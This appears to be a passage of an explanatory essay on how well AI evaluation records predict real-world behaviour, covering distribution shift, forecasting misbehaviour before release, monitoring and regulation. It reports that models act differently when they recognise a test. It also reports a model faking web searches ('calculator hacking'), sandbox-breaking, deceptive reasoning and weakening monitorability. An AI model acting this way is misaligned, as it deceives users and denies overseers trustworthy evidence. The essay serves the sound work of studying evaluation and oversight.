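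Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the general statistical reason. If two explanations of what is hidden imply exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. For example, 1,000 recorded cases of a disease could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors found half, or 10,000 of which they found a tenth. Recording more cases would not show which is true, but testing a random sample of people would.

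### The theorem and its assumptions

Friedl and colleagues call a model honest if it always gives the answer that it considers most probable. They call it an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator, the person or program marking it, considers most probable. Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. Training rewards an answer exactly when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
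2. The evaluator is never wrong in the training situations.
3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one other situation.
4. The training method is indifferent between all models that do as well as possible in training. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

If all four hold, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

In training, the evaluator's best guess and the best guess about the truth are always the same, so a model that gives either one gets the full reward. One possible model gives the evaluator's best guess in every situation. It does as well as possible in training, so by the fourth condition the method may produce it. By the third condition, there is a situation in which this model gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though a better one is available to it.

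A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If a model can learn to predict those mistakes, every model that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator, like the X-ray program that learned to miss the early disease that its radiologists missed. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

### How far the result reaches

The main theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but it gives no probability. The chance could be one in a billion or close to certain. Much of the conclusion also follows directly from the fourth condition, that training could produce any model with a perfect score. If one such model is dishonest, then training could produce a dishonest model. The theorem adds a proof that such a model exists even when every mark in training is correct.

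Real training methods find some rules more easily than others, so they are unlikely to produce all of them equally often. It is hard to say whether this favours honesty. An evaluation simulator has to track both the facts and what the evaluator fails to notice, which is more complicated than reporting the facts. But a language model first learns to predict what people write, and people write what they believe, so it may already be good at predicting their mistakes by the time its developers start rewarding correct answers. The BERT models had nearly equal scores but relied on stereotypes to different degrees, which suggests that in some cases training does not consistently favour one rule.

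Other assumptions idealise the model. It must do as well as possible in every training situation, make no mistakes about its own inputs, and describe the world with the same variables as its developers. Real models don't meet these conditions. An imperfect model might fail to learn an evaluator's rare mistakes, and so remain honest where the companion theorem implies that a perfect one would not. But if a model had concepts that people lack, it would be harder even to define an honest answer, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge.

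The result is also limited to methods that reward a model for its answers. A method that used information about the model's inner workings might be able to favour honest models. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods but offer no solution.

A developer can also ask a model questions whose answers will soon come to light, and mark its responses later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the prediction until 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet through a telescope about one degree from the predicted place. Suppose the engineer would be wrong about 5% of the questions put to the model. A model that predicts the engineer's opinion would then have only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 of them right in a row. A hundred delayed answers could therefore show whether the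 model is giving the truth or the engineer's opinion, which ten million immediate answers could not do. It would still be uncertain whether a model that is honest about things people will find out is also honest about things they never will.

### How much of a good record survives in practice

None of this shows how often a good record actually misleads people. One of the more complete medical examples is a program that estimated from chest X-rays whether a patient had Covid. Its developers tested it on later images from their own hospitals and on images from two outside institutions, then ran it live in a group of 12 hospitals. Their measure was the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with Covid than to one without it, so guessing would yield 0.5. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic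 Support Tool* (2021) gives these results:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Later images from the developers' hospitals | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| Live use in 12 hospitals | 0.70 |

In live use, the program kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. It did worse than at either outside institution, even though the hospital group using it had supplied many of its training images. So other changes matter besides a change of hospital, and a good result elsewhere did not guarantee an equally good one in daily practice. But the live result then stayed the same for 19 weeks, so in this case a record from real use was a good guide to more of the same use.

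There is also good evidence that models with better records usually perform better after a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary test cases and on shifted ones, including new collections of photographs, satellite images and pictures of wild animals. The two scores rose together, often almost in a straight line, across models with different designs, amounts of data and lengths of training.

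Accuracy can fall sharply even when models' scores before and after a shift lie on a straight line. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on ordinary cases and 60%, 75% and 82.5% after a shift. The points lie exactly on a line and the models keep their ranking, but the best one makes three and a half times as many mistakes as before. A buyer could use the ordinary scores to choose between the three, but could not predict how well the chosen model would do after the shift unless somebody had already tested other models on labelled cases from the new setting.

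This result is consistent with the experiment on fifty copies of ResNet-50, whose ordinary scores predicted almost nothing. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality, while the fifty copies all scored within a fraction of a point of each other. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a stronger type of network, which scored 86% on ordinary pictures and 56% on pixelated ones, compared with 76% and 20% for ResNet-50. A record is therefore much more useful for telling a good model from a mediocre one than for choosing between two good ones.

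The pattern has exceptions even among models of different quality. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificially damaged pictures and for images of tissue samples. In *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), two families of image models fell on two separate lines, so a model that scored higher on ordinary pictures than one from the other family did not necessarily do better on the changed ones. On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the correlation was zero. The severity of a model's mistakes on ordinary pictures was a better guide than their number. For example, mistaking one breed of dog for another is a better sign than mistaking a dog for a bus.

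Models with higher ordinary scores can even do worse after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A developer who always releases the model with the highest score may then be choosing the worst one for the new setting.

### Whether passing one unfamiliar test predicts passing another

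Developers often test a language model on one set of unfamiliar cases and take a good result as a sign that it has learned the task properly. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines that inference by comparing the results of OLMo2, an open language model, on several unfamiliar test sets for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that is better at the task overall tends to do better on all of them, so the researchers first removed the part of each result that the model's score on familiar cases could explain. The remaining differences showed no clear pattern, and doing unexpectedly well on one kind of unfamiliar case was not a dependable sign of doing well on another.

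More varied training can help a model handle new conditions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes two models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers trained them on examples of many kinds of misleading shortcut, then tested them on kinds that were not in the training. The more kinds the training included, the better both models did on the new ones, but the worse they did on ordinary pictures.

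Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how common misleading pictures will be in deployment, which we can't learn from the model's training record. Suppose the extra training raises the model's accuracy on misleading pictures from 40% to 70% and lowers it on ordinary ones from 90% to 86%. Overall accuracy then improves only if more than about 12% of the pictures in deployment are misleading.

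What a good score proves also depends on how the developer obtained it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on this test almost to zero, although giving advice is quite unlike facing a dilemma oneself. Training on cases close to the test also improved the score, but separate audits found no improvement. Anyone who relies on such a score therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar cases.

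## How performance in use is estimated before and after release

Using a test score to predict performance in use requires assuming that future cases will resemble the tested ones in some respect. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) uses the term "transferability assumption" for a common version of this, the assumption that a good test score shows the system has the wider ability the test is supposed to measure. Developers have several methods that rely on weaker assumptions.

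### Reweighting the test cases

The cheapest method is to reuse an old test. The developer sorts the test cases into groups, works out the success rate in each group, and averages those rates, weighting each by the group's expected share of cases in use. For the X-ray program, success rates of 98% on sharp images and 60% on blurred ones gave estimates of about 94% for the hospital and 71% for the field clinic. The developer can get the same result by weighting each test image by its group's share in use divided by its group's share in the test. To estimate the clinic's rate, a sharp image from the hospital test counts as 0.3 / 0.9, or a third of an image, and a blurred one counts as 0.7 / 0.1, or seven images.

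The estimate of 71% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, because it depends mostly on the 100 blurred images among the 1,000 in the hospital test. A test of 1,000 images from the clinic itself would have a margin of about three points.

Reweighting assumes that the program does equally well on blurred images wherever they come from. If restless patients cause the blur at the hospital and an old machine causes it at the clinic, the 60% may not hold at the clinic. The developer also has to know the clinic's mix of images. If the clinic sees a kind of image that the test didn't contain, the developer has no results for that kind to reweight.

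### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with millions of users can use their conversations with an earlier model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release the same grading model checks its accuracy against real traffic. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using the method in its safety reviews.

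The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how often the released model misbehaved. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 comparable cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The researchers correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases using replayed conversations, and in 7 using OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

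They also tried a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, that every kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were more accurate than this for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The previous model's rates were therefore usually the better guide where little had changed, but nobody can be sure before release which kinds those will be.

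The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the replay software and the real product seem to explain most of this error, rather than changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the replay software had matched the product perfectly.

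The method assumes that people will ask the new model what they asked the old one, in the same environment. But people may find new uses for a more capable model, and the main sample left out business customers, uploaded files and OpenAI's coding tool. The environment is especially hard to copy for agents, because an untested agent running on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When this model could consult a copy of the code and records of past tool results, a third model could tell the real session from the simulated one only about half the time, no better than guessing.

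Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was about 2.4-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among one million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then reweighting the results to correct for it. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about poisons, and that the model gives a disastrous answer in one in 10,000 of those. A random million conversations would include about 1,000 on poisons and probably no disaster. A million conversations on poisons would include about 100 disasters, and dividing that rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. This works only if the developer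 already suspects that conversations about poisons are risky.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a small test. They rely on extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. A model that nearly always refuses a question may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer, and researchers can measure that chance even if one has not yet appeared.

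1. For each test question, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour.
2. They turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one question in n exceeds should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n.
4. They extend the line to the number of questions they expect in use.

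If the line fits, then −ln p for the riskiest question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose that it halves:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tried 1,000 questions once each might see no harmful answer, but the trend implies that one question among 100,000 will get a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

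Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still more informative than a test with no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

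The forecast assumes that questions in use come from the same source as the test questions, but attackers break this assumption when they adapt their questions to the model's answers. The forecast also assumes that the line continues beyond the data. If a fault appears only when a question contains one rare phrase, questions without the phrase may carry no extra risk, and the ten highest scores will not reveal the fault. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, whereas popular models answer billions a day.

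### When a model can tell that it is in a test

These methods also assume that a model treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can break this assumption. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share f of the cases it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test in a share a of test cases. The failure rate in the test is then

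(1 − a) × f.

If a model fails on one in 1,000 cases it treats as real, but identifies 96% of test cases as tests and never fails on those, its failure rate in testing will be one in 25,000. A run of 10,000 test cases would then have a 67% chance of containing no failures, although the model would fail about ten times in 10,000 cases it treated as real. Adding test cases would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing, which is the wrong rate. The problem arises because the model can distinguish tests from use; a model that treated every case as training would behave the same in both.

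The 96% figure comes from a real test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still behave normally, so the distortion may be far smaller than in the example. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Tests don't always make a model look better than it is, since Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it interprets a test as a puzzle.

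Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1% of scenarios in one test, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Better behaviour probably explains much of such a large drop, but the test alone can't show how much. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested, according to its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026).

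Replaying real conversations makes tests harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It picked out 99 to 100% of those from standard tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so the replays looked about as natural as real use. Replaying helps less with dangerous situations that almost never come up in ordinary traffic, because developers have to invent them and models recognise invented situations most easily.

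### Examining the model's reasons

Someone who knows why a model gets the right answers can ask whether the same reason will hold elsewhere. The Covid program relied partly on letter markers, which differ between hospitals. Mukundan and colleagues give a contrasting example, a program that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors define the disease partly by damage visible in such photographs, so there is a medical reason to expect the program to work on new patients, although differences in image quality could still cause errors.

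Evaluators can often read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues measured how much this helped them forecast misaligned behaviour, such as deception, from the public WildChat conversations. Graders who could read the reasoning had an average error of 2.5-fold, compared with 3.1-fold for graders who could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

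This approach assumes that the reasons evaluators find actually drive the model and will still do so in new cases. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut points out that an agent could write harmless reasoning while planning a deception. Evaluators can look at the numbers inside the network instead, but Plaut notes that these need much interpretation before anyone can describe them as a goal.

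### Training a model to ask for help

Plaut proposes accepting that unfamiliar cases will come up and training models to recognise them and ask for help. In one example, a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. One day a vase is in the way. Nothing in the robot's training settles whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral, so it can't work out the answer and should ask.

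Asking for help makes a model's remaining answers more accurate only if it asks more often about cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model is right about 98% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in ten is unfamiliar. Without help, it is right 93.2% of the time. If it asks for help with 80 of every 100 unfamiliar cases and 50 of every 900 familiar ones, it will be right about 96.9% of the cases it still answers. If it asks equally often but at random, its accuracy on the rest stays at 93.2%.

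Plaut and colleagues tried this on the video-game agent that runs past the coin. At every step, the agent could carry on or hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best. The first was to ask for help whenever the agent was unsure of its next move. The second was to ask with a small fixed probability at each step, so an agent that had been playing for a long time had probably already asked. Some more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking on randomly chosen levels. Plaut suspects this is because moving one small coin changes the picture so little. The fixed-probability rule worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

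The method depends on the model noticing when a case is unfamiliar, so it would not help the chatbot with the outdated sales tax rate, whose questions all look familiar. Plaut accepts the objection that a model with bad aims would avoid asking, but intends the method as part of training, where the agent would learn to be unsure of its true objective and so have a reason to ask. The method is not a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong aims.

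### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn from real use while limiting the number of people at risk, as in a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products, without a doctor's visit ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

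If each patient gets one decision and the physician notices every mistake, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is as follows.

| How often the system makes the mistake | Within 100 patients | Within 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, but will probably see only common mistakes. Reviewing the next 400 should reveal mistakes that happen about once in 100 decisions, but some patients may have started the wrong treatment by then.

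The weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing change. Suppose the physician checks 20 decisions a week and investigates whenever two or more are wrong. This will happen in fewer than 2% of weeks if the system's error rate stays at 1%, but in about 61% of weeks if the rate jumps to 10%, so the physician will probably notice such a jump within two weeks. A rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for months.

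Other mistakes could escape all these checks. A physician who sees the same misleading photograph as the system may make the same mistake, and one who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the next less carefully. Checking prescriptions doesn't show which patients the system wrongly turned away. A side effect that appears after two months will be found only if someone follows up.

Staged release relies on later patients resembling earlier ones. If the first 500 are mostly teenagers and the company then advertises to pregnant women, the early results will be a poor guide to later performance. The short list of treatments limits how much the cases can vary and how much harm a mistake can do.

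### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

Drugs also reach the public in stages, through small trials, then larger ones, then reports of side effects after approval. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared AI systems to drugs to argue that people can rely on AI systems they don't understand. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, have shown that the drugs are effective. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, think the comparison is a good source of ideas for testing AI but doesn't show that the same kind of trial will be enough.

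A drug helps only at certain doses, in certain patients and alongside certain other treatments, so its developers have to find those limits, through trials, as well as the molecule. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to record the same kind of limits for an AI system, including who should use it, on what equipment, with what quality of data and for what purpose. They distinguish reliability in the tested conditions from reliability in a new setting, which a user can judge by comparing that setting with the record. A field clinic where 70% of images are blurred could see from the record that the X-ray program's developers had tested it on a very different mix of images.

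A randomised trial can also measure the effect of using a system, which differs from the system's accuracy. Mukundan and colleagues stress that a program may predict outcomes well without improving them for those who use it. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is an example. Ratti and Zuchowski point to a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In the full results, published since then by Gommers and colleagues in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening..." (January 2026), radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The trial tested radiologists and the program together in ordinary clinics, so it depended much less on guesses about how people would use the program.

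The comparison with drug trials fails in other respects. A pill made this year contains the same molecule as one made last year, but a company may replace its AI model every few months, so a trial that takes years, as the Swedish one did, could end after the model has been replaced. People's bodies also change more slowly than the questions they put to a chatbot. And unlike a drug, a model may guess that it is being tested. Researchers give some patients a dummy pill because patients know they are in a trial, but there is no equally simple way to deal with a model's guesses.

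### Monitoring in use

Smart, James and colleagues (2020) warn in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people who rely on a model because of its success rate should continually check that it still fits the population it serves. This is hard because nobody has a list of right answers to compare with the model's once it is in use.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes a way to monitor agents without such a list. In one example, an agent watches for leaks of liquid hydrogen during refuelling. A detector flags sensor readings unlike those in training, and a second tool shows a human operator the agent's internal workings. The operator then decides whether the agent is handling the new situation or needs a safe fallback.

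The detector assumes that failures come with unfamiliar inputs. But a new sensor may produce unfamiliar readings that the agent handles well, and after too many false alarms the operator will learn to ignore them. If the right response has changed but the readings look the same, the detector will not raise an alarm.

Companies often use one language model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of those ten but also flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Somebody then has to check them all or accept many needless interruptions.

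Such monitoring also appears to be getting harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra also found that, in some tests, monitors that read the model's reasoning were less effective than before. A monitor's own record can therefore go out of date too, because a monitor that caught 90% of one model's harmful actions may catch a smaller share of the next model's.

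### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combined several kinds of evidence to argue that there was little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Its grounds included good experience with earlier models, tests of the current ones, doubts that the models could do much in secret, and safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic listed several limitations, including that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that abilities might change suddenly in larger models.

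Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

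The reason for a verdict matters because a verdict that rests on a model's limited capabilities is little evidence about the next model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that a model with such aims could carry them out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the 1% becomes 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%, even if the other two probabilities stay the same.

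METR has since reviewed a different section of the same report, about AI systems that speed up AI research, and had much more access to Anthropic's data this time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

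### What a regulator can require

A regulator can require a company to state the conditions for which it has evidence, and to limit the product's use to those conditions. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a validity case for any AI system that seriously affects people's rights or opportunities. The institution names the exact claim it relies on, sets out the evidence, and explains where the claim stops applying. The evidence has to answer three questions:

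- **Construct validity:** does the output mean what the institution takes it to mean?
- **Internal validity:** does the evidence support the claim in the setting that the researchers studied?
- **External validity:** does that support extend to the people, places and times in which the institution will use the system?

An employer's program might accurately predict how long people stay in a job. If the employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness and rejects the applicant, that inference lacks construct validity, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers. The predictions may also lack external validity, because the program was trained on data about people the employer had hired and may be wrong about the kinds of people the employer used to reject.

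The EU's AI Act already contains some rules of this kind, on testing high-risk systems, examining what their data are supposed to measure, and informing the organisations that use them. However, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes the same three kinds of validity, but it is voluntary.

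Mukundan and colleagues add that when the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. For the X-ray program, a regulator might approve only sharp images from listed scanners and require hospitals to report each month the share of their images that are blurred. A hospital whose share rose well above the tested 10% would have to stop using the program on those images or test it again. Such conditions are much harder to write for a chatbot that will attempt any question, so a regulator might set them for particular uses the company advertises, such as medical advice.

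A regulator could also make developers publish their forecasts before release and the measured rates afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both in the safety reports that accompany new models. People reading a developer's new forecast could then check how accurate its earlier ones were. The forecast for calculator hacking, for example, was 21 times too low.
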